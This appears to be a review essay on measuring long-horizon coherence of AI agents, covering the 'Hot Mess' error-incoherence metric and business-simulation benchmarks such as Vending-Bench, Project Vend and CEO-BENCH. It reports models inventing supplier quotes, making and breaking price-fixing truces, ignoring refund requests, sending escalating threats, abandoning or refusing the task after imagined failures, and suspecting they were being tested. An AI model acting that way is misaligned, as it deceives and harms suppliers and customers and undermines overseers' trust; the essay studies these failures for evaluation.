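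Some of these failures are very simple. In the study of economic preferences, all but one of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) favoured the first option on the menu, to varying degrees. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Romanou and colleagues in which rewording that kept the meaning lowered accuracy by up to 12%.

### The "Hot Mess" measure

*The Hot Mess of AI* itself is about a different question. When an AI system fails, does it consistently pursue the wrong outcome, or does it produce a different outcome each time? Hägele and colleagues, who did the work in a research programme run by Anthropic, split a model's error into two parts:

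error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much the separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance, summed over all questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

A model's incoherence score is 0 if it makes the same error every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Here the model stays fixed, and the researchers give it each question at least 30 times.

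Suppose a question has five options, A to E, and A is correct. Each answer can be written as five numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest (a "one-hot" answer), so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). A "steady" model picks B 80% of the time and C 20%. Its average answer is (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), and the squared distance from that average to the correct answer is 1² + 0.8² + 0.2² = 1.68. The squared distance from the average is 0.08 for B and 1.28 for C, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Adding 1.68 and 0.32 gives 2, the squared distance between any wrong answer and the correct one. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this total, or 0.32/2 = 0.16.

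A "scattered" model picks each of the four wrong options equally often. The same calculation gives 0.375, although both models score zero on the question.

| Model | Picks | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | B 80%, C 20% | 1.68 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Scattered | B, C, D, E 25% each | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Mostly right | A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

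This matches the version for squared error (the Brier score) in the paper's appendix. The main results use a version based on the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, and Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with both versions. They don't calculate error-incoherence for right-or-wrong scoring, because the two parts don't simply add up across questions under that scoring.

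The model that is mostly right has by far the highest value, although it rarely errs and always makes the same mistake. In the squared-error version, a model that is never right can't reach 0.5, however much its guesses vary. The value describes only the make-up of a model's errors, so a high value doesn't mean that the model behaves erratically overall, and error rates have to be reported alongside it.

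### What the "Hot Mess" experiments found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all now more than a year old. The models answered science questions from GPQA and general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and tried to fix software problems from SWE-bench. A unit test added to bias if the model's code failed it in all 30 runs, and to both bias and variance if the code failed it in only some. The models also answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would object to being disconnected. In an extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to such a question almost every time.

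The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on questions they find hard, so difficulty could explain the rise. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. But telling models to reason more improved accuracy and, except in Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence.

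Averaging E answers also helped, because variance fell as 1/E while bias stayed the same. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average orders it has already sent to a supplier.

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group of MMLU questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger ones reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The paper also reports an older survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them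 by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

### Objections to the "Hot Mess" paper

Much of the criticism is about the word "incoherence", which the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses without qualification as the name of its measure. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the word suggests muddled behaviour in general. A model with almost no error could score near 1 if its remaining error were variance, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score 0. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

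RobertM also objects that in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, answers that two of the three kinds of evidence show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two are the survey and the tiny trained models, while the evidence from actual language models is mixed. Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship inconsistent in their revised blog post.

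There is a deeper disagreement about what the measure implies for safety. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM replies that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a propensity. This seems right, because a weak model that keeps giving the same wrong answer in chemistry has a large bias without pursuing anything. Sohl-Dickstein thinks that trends measured in small models are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments, and that a model whose errors are mostly variance is less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently. However, the measure compares separate attempts, so a model that adopted a different wrong goal in every run would have high error-incoherence even if it pursued each goal competently to the end.

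Conversely, a model that drifts from profit to sales volume in every run makes consistent errors even though it fails to keep its goal. So error-incoherence mostly measures consistency across repeated attempts, and measures little of the other kinds of coherence. The author who replied to RobertM likewise listed the consistency of errors within one transcript as something the paper didn't study.

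The finding on reasoning length may have little to do with the models. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can justify more. Answers from longer attempts would then scatter more, like those of the scattered model, without being less accurate. The comparison within questions doesn't rule this out. This explanation would matter less for the software tasks, which have no short list of answers to argue for.

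*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes three reasons an agent may behave inconsistently. It may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. To tell these apart, the post proposes first repeating the important information just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it had lost track. If it doesn't, the next step is to give it an explicit way to ask for more information. Any failures that remain point to its values. The author expects lost information to explain most cases but hasn't run the test.

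### Kinds of persistence

"Long-term" performance combines several things as well. Zhu and Cai divide persistence into six kinds:

- Interaction persistence keeps the conversation available from one turn to the next.
- Task persistence lets an agent pause work and resume it later.
- Episodic memory stores observations and reflections from earlier encounters.
- Skill persistence preserves procedures that the agent has learned, such as a program for checking invoices.
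- Environmental persistence means that the world keeps its changes, or goes on changing, while the agent isn't looking.
- Authority persistence means that the agent keeps its passwords or permissions after the original interaction.

A model's behaviour can be coherent in one sense without being coherent in another. Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters run by language models, had episodic memory and a persistent world. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, built up a library of reusable skills. Neither showed that an agent can responsibly hold a permission for months.

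Imagine two agents that each run a shop for a year and finish with $3,000. One lost money because it forgot what suppliers had told it in the spring. The other remembered everything but kept buying stock with a company card after the owner had told it to stop. Vending-Bench scores a run by its final balance, so it would rate them equally. Better notes might fix the first problem, while the second requires a card that stops working when the agent's permission ends. Because the harness supplies much of the memory and the owner supplies the authority, the model may not be the cause of a low score. Zhu and Cai recommend reporting each kind of failure separately. They also find much stronger evidence that agents can complete bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

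An evaluator who wants to test coherence therefore has to decide which kind is at stake and build the test around it:

| Kind of coherence | Sign of failure | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a goal | Later actions serve a subgoal or a different aim | A long run with competing aims, including some runs that start from a history of drift |
| Keeping track of the world | The model acts on stock, orders or events that don't exist | Facts that change out of sight, and a log of the true state |
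| Same answer on repeated attempts | Results differ between identical runs | Many runs from the same starting state, with a separate record of errors |
| Consistent choices | Preferences form a cycle, or their strengths don't fit one ranking | All pairs from three or more options, with repeats and both orders |
| Same action after rewording | A new description changes the decision | Matched problems with the same facts, actions and payoffs |

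## What does one long simulation measure, and does it match real operation?

Backlund and Petersson designed Vending-Bench to measure long-horizon coherence separately from skill. METR had already found that AI agents gain much less from extra time than people do, but its tasks involved difficult research, so an agent may have failed only because the work was too hard. If a model can order drinks and set prices for a vending machine in January but does neither in May, it probably didn't stop because the work was too hard.

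Backlund and Petersson also founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has since put models in charge of real vending machines and shops. These businesses offer some evidence on whether a model that makes money in the simulation would also make money from real customers.

### How the simulation works

The model begins with $500, no stock and no suppliers. It searches the web for products that sell well in vending machines and for wholesalers near its address, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they offer. If a wholesaler's address is real, a program looks up what that company sells, and GPT-4o writes a reply overnight. An order must list the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number that the wholesaler can charge. The goods go to a storeroom first.

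The model can operate the machine only by giving written instructions to a second language model, which stands in for a human worker and can fill the machine, collect the cash, set prices and count what is left. The machine has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The model can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what sold and whether it has new email.

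Customers exist only as a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, a base level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words, and the simplest equation that fits their description is

daily sales = B × (1 + e × (p − p₀) / p₀) × M + noise,

where B is the base level, p is the model's price, p₀ is the reference price and e is the elasticity, a negative number. M combines the effects of the weekday, the month, the weather and the range of products on offer. Too many products can cut sales by up to half. The program rounds the result and never sells more than the machine holds.

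Suppose a can costs $1 wholesale and has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. With M at 1 and no noise, the machine makes a profit of $10 a day at a price of $2. At $1.60 it sells 13 cans but makes only $7.80, and at $2.40 it sells 7 and makes $9.80. A model that tracked only the number of cans sold would therefore cut the price too far. GPT-4o mini made roughly this mistake. It sold more items than the person who tried the task but priced them too low and ended with less money.

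The original score is the model's net worth at the end, which includes its cash, any cash still in the machine, and unsold stock valued at the wholesale price.

### The first results, from February 2025

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models, all now long out of date, and one person. These are some of the results:

| Participant | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average items sold | Share of run before sales stopped |
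|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 473 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |

Sonnet's results varied widely around its average. It increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four but earned much less on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 because of a single good run. In its other four, it failed within days without selling anything.

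Net worth is also an odd measure of failure. Sonnet's lowest result, $476, is the starting money minus twelve daily fees. That is more than GPT-4o's average net worth, although GPT-4o sold 258 items per run. A model that gives up immediately can therefore outscore one that keeps a bad business going for two months, even though the second is arguably more coherent.

The human result is a rough guide at best, because it comes from one person's single attempt. That person had no earlier knowledge of the task and completed 67 simulated days in five hours, using the same tools. Sonnet had longer to earn, with runs averaging about 124 days, but it also earned more per day, roughly $14 compared with the person's $5. The person thought bankruptcy would have been very unlikely in repeated attempts.

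### How the runs broke down

Most of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake of trying to restock too early. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the model sent its worker to fill the machine. The worker reported an error because the goods would only arrive later that day. A person could have checked again in the afternoon, but many of the models concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

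In its shortest run, Sonnet announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money for goods that had arrived, and sent daily threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped using its tools and instead described its actions in prose for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but hundreds of messages later it found the date on an old email, concluded that its goods had arrived and started selling again.

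These runs combine two kinds of failure. The model first lost track of its stock, acting as if goods were in the storeroom when they weren't, and then stopped pursuing its goal. The second failure is more alarming, because people who run shops are sometimes wrong about deliveries too. But the number of collapses also depended on a quirk of the simulation, the time of day when goods arrived. If they had arrived overnight, many of the runs might have avoided the problem that triggered the collapse, and the same models would have looked more coherent.

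Removing the daily fee didn't help GPT-4o mini either. It sold no more than before, apparently because it kept skipping to the next day when it didn't have to earn money.

### Did the models run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that the growing amount of text the models had to process can't fully explain these failures. They compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its 30,000-token window of recent history filled up. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, and o3-mini for 34. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its window was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

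However, the correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without it the correlation is 0.81 across the other eight models in the same table. Even that wouldn't prove that full windows cause failure. A model that sends many messages per simulated day fills its window early and also reaches the 2,000-message limit early, so the two dates would tend to move together anyway.

The delay is better evidence. The input stops growing once the window is full, so a failure 51 days later must have another cause. But a full window also drops its oldest messages, and a model could fail because it has forgotten something. Backlund and Petersson partly tested this by giving GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The model did worse with the larger windows, so seeing more of its history didn't help. The typical breakdown also began with a delivery email from only a few days earlier,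 which may well still have been in the window.

Notes made less difference than they might have. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never looked one up, although writing them may have helped its reasoning.

### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

Andon Labs revised the simulation after operating real machines. Its page for Vending-Bench 2 describes suppliers who quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and then try to switch to a worse one. Even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can, so the model has to negotiate. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The model gets better tools for notes and reminders. Each run now covers a year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

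The score is now only the money in the bank at the end of the year, and the model's instructions include this rule. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, so a good manager would let it run down as the year ends. In the first version's Sonnet run with the highest net worth, the model kept ordering new goods while older ones sat in the storeroom, which the new rule would penalise.

By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol had $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 had $11,182. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, though Andon Labs ran the newest models six times. Small gaps mean little with so few runs. For example, Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but the leaderboard lists margins of $2,094 and $1,181 for the two models.

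The best score has risen by about $822 a month, based on a trend line that Andon Labs fits only through models that set a record when they came out. The line leaves out several newer models that did worse than older ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422. The newest result is from November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs.

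Astra, the leader, made about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks possible. Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or $62,212, which it rounds to roughly $63,000. The remaining 63 days presumably allow for finding suppliers and learning what sells. The $63,000 is a calculation, not a sum that a person has earned in the simulation, although Epoch AI describes the gap as a shortfall from skilled human performance.

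### What the final balance mixes together

In the first version, coherence explained much of the difference between models, since most of them eventually stopped selling. This is less true of the best models now. Andon Labs finds that the top performers use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices. If all the leading models keep working until December, steadiness can't explain much of the difference between them. Bargaining and calculation, which were supposed to be the easy parts, probably explain more of it.

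The purchase price alone can change the balance substantially. A shop that sells 20 cans a day for 300 days sells 6,000 cans. If it pays $1.00 per can instead of $1.35, it saves $2,100. That is more than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged $9,619, and Opus 5.

Those two prices come from a simulation run described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices. So part of the final balance can come from a willingness to lie, which is a propensity, although the leaderboard presents the balance as a measure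 of ability.

Models also misremember prices, and in an email an honest mistake can look exactly like a lie. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. This rule is sensible, but somebody has to read the transcripts to apply it, because the balance is the same whether the model lied or misremembered.

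Knowledge of the test can affect the balance too. Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in Vending-Bench and recalled from the paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, which should have helped it. But 新智元 reports that the model suspected its trading partners of being fake and took a supplier's closure for a trap. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Suspicion may explain its rank better than poor business skills or losing track of stock, but the rank alone doesn't distinguish these causes, and the report doesn't include a run in which the model lacked that suspicion.

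The balance doesn't include the fees for running the model, which are about $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

### Competition, price agreements and broken promises

Vending-Bench Arena puts several models in charge of competing vending machines at the same location. The models can trade and agree to cooperate, but each has its own score. In July 2026, Andon Labs ran it with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

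TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' finding that Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as minimum prices and dividing up the products. It knew the relevant law, so the cause of this behaviour must be how it tends to use that knowledge when profit is the goal.

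Opus 5 treated customers in much the same way. Over six games it paid $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and effort by ignoring refund emails, because there was no clear penalty.

Opus 5 had the highest score on the ordinary leaderboard at the time, but it didn't win the competition, so the results don't clearly show that bad conduct is profitable. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The gap between the first two is too small to say much about which is the better competitor, but GPT-5.6 Sol won despite having paid nearly all the refunds. If the $655 was spread evenly over six games, it cost about $109 per game, or 1.5% of the final balance. A sum that small hardly affects the ranking, so two models can treat their customers completely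 differently and get almost the same score.

Later results also show no simple relation between conduct and money:

| Model | Average balance when alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, made and broke price agreements |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
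| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price agreements |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices |

The two models with clean records are at the top and the bottom of this list. Dishonesty can save money on an order, as the $1.00 soda shows, but Astra did best without it. An evaluator who saw only the balances would have taken the change from Astra to GPT-6 Sol for a small loss of profit. Andon Labs says GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model it has seen lie to suppliers.

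Some Claude models have behaved better than earlier ones but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer price cartels than with earlier models, but also a lower score. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and also earned less than its predecessor. Claude Fable 5 doesn't fit this pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes its conduct as a step back towards the earlier models, with the model finding ways to justify what it did, and Distill Intelligence, a site that collects news about companies, says that it underperformed as well. These models differ in far more than their honesty, so comparing their balances can't isolate how honesty affects earnings.

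In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other, and competition changed their balances more than their ranking. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. GPT-6 Sol was well ahead both alone and against the others. The other two swapped places, but their averages in competition were only $164 apart. Opus 5.5 averaged 12% less than it did alone, while the other two averaged about a quarter less. Opus 5.5's smaller drop may be chance, since there were only four games, or it may be better at coping with rivals than at running a machine alone.

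### Project Vend

In the first real test, a Claude model called Claudius ran a small vending business for staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It sold custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. It lost money, let employees talk it into steep discounts, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) briefly describes the test.

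Some early signs of this had appeared in the original simulation. A model could understand every part of the job and still lose money, and it could come to believe strange things about its own situation. Sonnet falsely believed that the FBI had taken over its business, and Claudius that it had a blazer, though neither question was difficult.

But the first simulation could not have revealed how easily the model could be talked into discounts, because an equation determined what its customers bought. They could refuse to buy a drink at $4, but they couldn't argue that they deserved it for $2 or tell colleagues when the argument worked. Anthropic's employees could do both.

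For the second phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models, gave Claudius better tools for research and record-keeping, had it follow fixed procedures, and added a second agent as chief executive. The business did better, but we can't tell which change was responsible. The newer model might have done as well with the old tools, or the old model might have resisted discounts if a procedure had required it to check the cost first. Including or omitting each of the four changes gives 16 combinations, and Anthropic had no matching shops in which to test the others. The customers may also have behaved differently, since the novelty of getting a free tungsten cube from a machine had presumably faded.

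Another office experiment gives a reason to doubt that a chief executive was enough. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's offices that also had one agent running the business and another acting as chief executive. They started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and ended in financial ruin. The shop and customers were different, and journalists may be unusually keen to see such a machine fail, but the result shows that a second agent doesn't guarantee sensible purchases.

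### Andon Labs' other businesses

By August 2025, Andon Labs had placed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could request new products and custom orders over Slack, an office messaging service. People still did the physical work, sometimes for a fee. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods, but this figure can't be compared with the simulation's balances, which are calculated after subtracting the cost of stock.

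In 2026 the company put Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model, in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and its two human employees. Luna received $100,000 and a company credit card, and the shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent is about $250 a day, so the starting money would cover it for around 400 days if there were no other costs. In Vending-Bench, $500 covers the $2 daily fee for 250 days. By this measure the financial pressure is roughly similar, except that Luna also has to pay wages.

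The work is less similar to real operation. The simulated worker does what the model asks or reports an error. A real employee may be ill, misunderstand an instruction or disagree with it, and a manager who handles this badly could lose the employee. Vending-Bench can't show whether a model would handle these problems well, however long the run.

Other businesses make different demands on a model. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast episode, the founders also discuss a café in Sweden and the trouble with perishable goods. The published description of the original simulation includes no goods that spoil, so a model that orders too many drinks can sell them later, whereas a café that orders too much milk has to throw it away. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, another of the company's agents, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on one event held for publicity. Judged by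 the final balance, that event would look like a mistake even if it brought in customers the following year.

Observer notes that Andon Labs runs Luna's shop mainly to find out what the agent can't handle and improve its tests, rather than to make a profit. For example, the difficult suppliers and refund demands in Vending-Bench 2 came from experience with real machines. They make the second version more realistic than the first, but they aren't successful predictions, because the real shops had already shown that they mattered.

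### How well do the two match?

The simulation and real operation differ most clearly in how the models treated customers. Claudius gave away too much, while Opus 5 in the Arena paid almost no refunds. They were different models with different instructions, so the setting may not explain all of the difference, but the incentives also differed. An office customer could keep talking to Claudius and could be pleased or annoyed with it in front of colleagues. A simulated customer who wanted a refund could send an email, and there was no visible penalty for Opus 5 if it ignored the request. An evaluator who used only the simulation might train a model to be more generous, which would be the wrong correction for a model that already gives discounts to anyone who asks.

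The match is better for basic record-keeping. In both settings, an agent has to know what it has ordered, what it paid and how much cash is left. A model that can't do this in the simulation is unlikely to manage it in a real shop with more products and more interruptions. A very low balance is therefore a useful warning, but a high balance is weaker evidence that a model is ready for real work, because the model may have earned it without dealing with a persuasive customer or an employee who says no.

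Nobody has yet shown that models rank in the same order in real shops as on the leaderboard. The seven office machines served staff at different companies, so a difference between two machines could easily come from their customers rather than the models. A fairer test would run several models in turn on the same machines, with the same instructions and tools, and compare their profits with their simulated balances. The test would need to run for a long time, because the seven machines had averaged only about $2,000 in sales each by August 2025, and at that scale a single expensive item, such as a PlayStation, could determine which model ranked last.

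## Do different environments test different parts of coherence?

Vending-Bench includes only some of the demands of running a real business, and other researchers have built environments around different ones. Researchers were already building small environments to test individual properties before today's language models existed. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released its AI safety gridworlds, simple games on a grid that each pose one safety problem, such as whether an agent will let people switch it off. Several of them keep a hidden score alongside the visible reward, which exposes an agent that earns the reward in a way its designers didn't want. Bsuite, which DeepMind released in 2019, has separate tests for abilities such as memory and exploration, and makes each test harder in small steps. In its memory test, an agent sees a cue and has to use it after a wait, which is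 longer in the harder versions.

If an agent fails that memory test only when the wait is long, the wait is fairly clearly the cause, because nothing else in the game has changed. A simulated company places dozens of demands on an agent at once, and its designers usually name one or two as what it tests. They may be wrong about which demand causes the failures. Even if they are right, models might still rank in the same order on two simulated companies with different demands.

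### Remembering who cheats

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts a model in charge of a startup with eight employees and $200,000 for a simulated year. The startup earns money by accepting tasks from clients and finishing them before a deadline. About a third of the clients cheat. Once the model accepts one of their tasks, the environment at least triples the work, so the startup almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty worth 35% of the advertised reward. These clients offer good money, so the model can't identify them by price.

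The harness shows the model only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad of its own notes. A model that lost money to a client in February and wrote nothing down may accept another task from the same client in June.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 12 models, averaging $1.27 million over three runs. GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Only two others made a profit on average. The top three accepted tasks from cheating clients about a quarter as often as the next best model. Half of the models accepted more of these tasks than random choice would have.

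He and colleagues call use of the scratchpad the strongest predictor of success. In their table, the rank correlation between how often a model wrote notes and how much money it ended with is about 0.66. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one exception, wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but averaged $103,000 and went bankrupt twice. Both Sonnet and Grok 4.20 failed to act on what they had written. In one run, Sonnet wrote down a rule to do one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. Grok noted that it had a month's money left and carried on as before. Gemini 3 Flash wrote hardly any notes, accepted 12 cheating tasks and failed them all, but still finished with $394,000 because it completed enough other work.

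The model can also check a client's record before accepting a task instead of relying on memory. One of its commands lists how many of each client's tasks have succeeded and failed, and the instructions recommend checking this list. A model that keeps working for a cheat may therefore have forgotten the earlier failures or never checked the list.

### Acting on hidden information

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, simulate a subscription-software company for 500 days. The model starts with $1 million and no customers, and works by writing programs that query the company's database and call 34 tools. It can't see what its customers want. Customer i accepts a plan at price C only if

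Qᵢ ≥ Rᵢ(C),

where Qᵢ is how good the product seems to that customer and Rᵢ(C) is the lowest quality the customer will accept at that price. The model knows C but has to infer the rest from cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network. Spending on research takes cash immediately, while any improvement arrives days or weeks later and varies in size. Meanwhile a competitor keeps raising the quality that customers expect.

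In their best of three runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The other 13 models never finished above the starting $1 million. Best runs overstate the leaders' performance, since Fable 5 also went bankrupt once and GPT-5.6 Sol twice. The score counts only the cash on day 500, so it can also reward decisions that would harm a company that had to keep operating. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run.

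A simple program that uses no language model made $15.8 million. It fixes prices from the start, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts only the company's computing capacity as usage changes. Chen and colleagues found its settings by trying many combinations, so it started with information the models lacked. Its success suggests that a company with the right settings hardly needs to adapt to a changing market, and that the difficulty lies mostly in finding those settings during the run. The models' advertising fits this explanation. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put more of their money into the best channel for each customer group than random guessing would, and three of the weakest models put in less.

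### Feedback that arrives at different speeds

In MerchantBench, the online store that Shi and colleagues built, the model sees a supplier's price rise in its next summary, but a refund or bad review can arrive up to about 12 days after an order. Suppliers normally take up to 47 hours to dispatch the order, transport takes up to 72 hours, and a problem may surface up to 168 hours after delivery. By then the model may have sold many more of the same faulty product. It has to trace the refund to the right listing and decide whether to remove that listing.

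Eight models each ran the store three times with the basic ReAct harness and three times with the better-equipped Hermes. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, ended with an average of RMB 59,460. Three people with no experience of online selling averaged RMB 217,610. They handled about 9,400 orders each, compared with 3,400 for the busiest combination.

The most striking failures were in keeping a goal or an accurate record. They had little to do with late feedback and could also happen in a shop with instant refunds. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 of one run that the store couldn't recover, and took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end date and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days to go. Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that removing weak products would send their customers to the others, and cut its range from 47 products to three.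 In a representative run, Kimi K2.6 responded to delayed feedback as it should, replacing a product after bad outcomes, yet it came second to last under Hermes.

Steady work didn't guarantee a good result either. Shi and colleagues measure steadiness by the share of opportunities at which a model acted during its least active 30 days. Under Hermes, the rank correlation between this share and final assets is 0.31. Qwen3.7-Max came first with a share of 22%. A fixed program with a share of 100% made RMB 24,480, less than six of the eight models did.

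### Working out the rules

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents three exploration tasks, none of which involves a shop or money. In Mystery Grid, the agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid to learn what five letters do. One letter, for example, adds two points if the number of steps so far is divisible by three and otherwise subtracts one. In the sequence task, the agent must infer five rules that transform strings of letters. In the genetics task, it must work out how an alien organism with three sets of genes inherits its traits. At the end of each task, the agent describes the rules it has found, and another language model grades the answer.

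The tasks in Luo and colleagues' paper require agents to keep proposing and testing explanations. Human participants did better than the five models, all from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the grid and genetics tasks when every model had the same number of steps, and all five did badly on the sequence task. The researchers think agents often settle on an early assumption and stop questioning it. Giving GLM-4.5 more steps helped little. Its score in Mystery Grid peaked at 7.3 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. According to the paper, it made better use of the extra steps when the harness cleared its history and prompted it to reread its notes.

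### Adding one difficulty at a time

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) come closest to the older approach. Their game takes place on a small grid, where the agent collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. They add four difficulties:

- The agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it, and some tiles follow rules it doesn't know.
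- The world changes during the game, as hazards spread and the agent is suddenly somewhere else.
- Some of what the agent sees is wrong, and some of its moves fail.
- The agent itself changes, so that an action becomes less reliable or costs more energy than before.

With all four active, each model played 50 games on each size of grid. The table gives the percentage it won.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
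|---|---|---|---|
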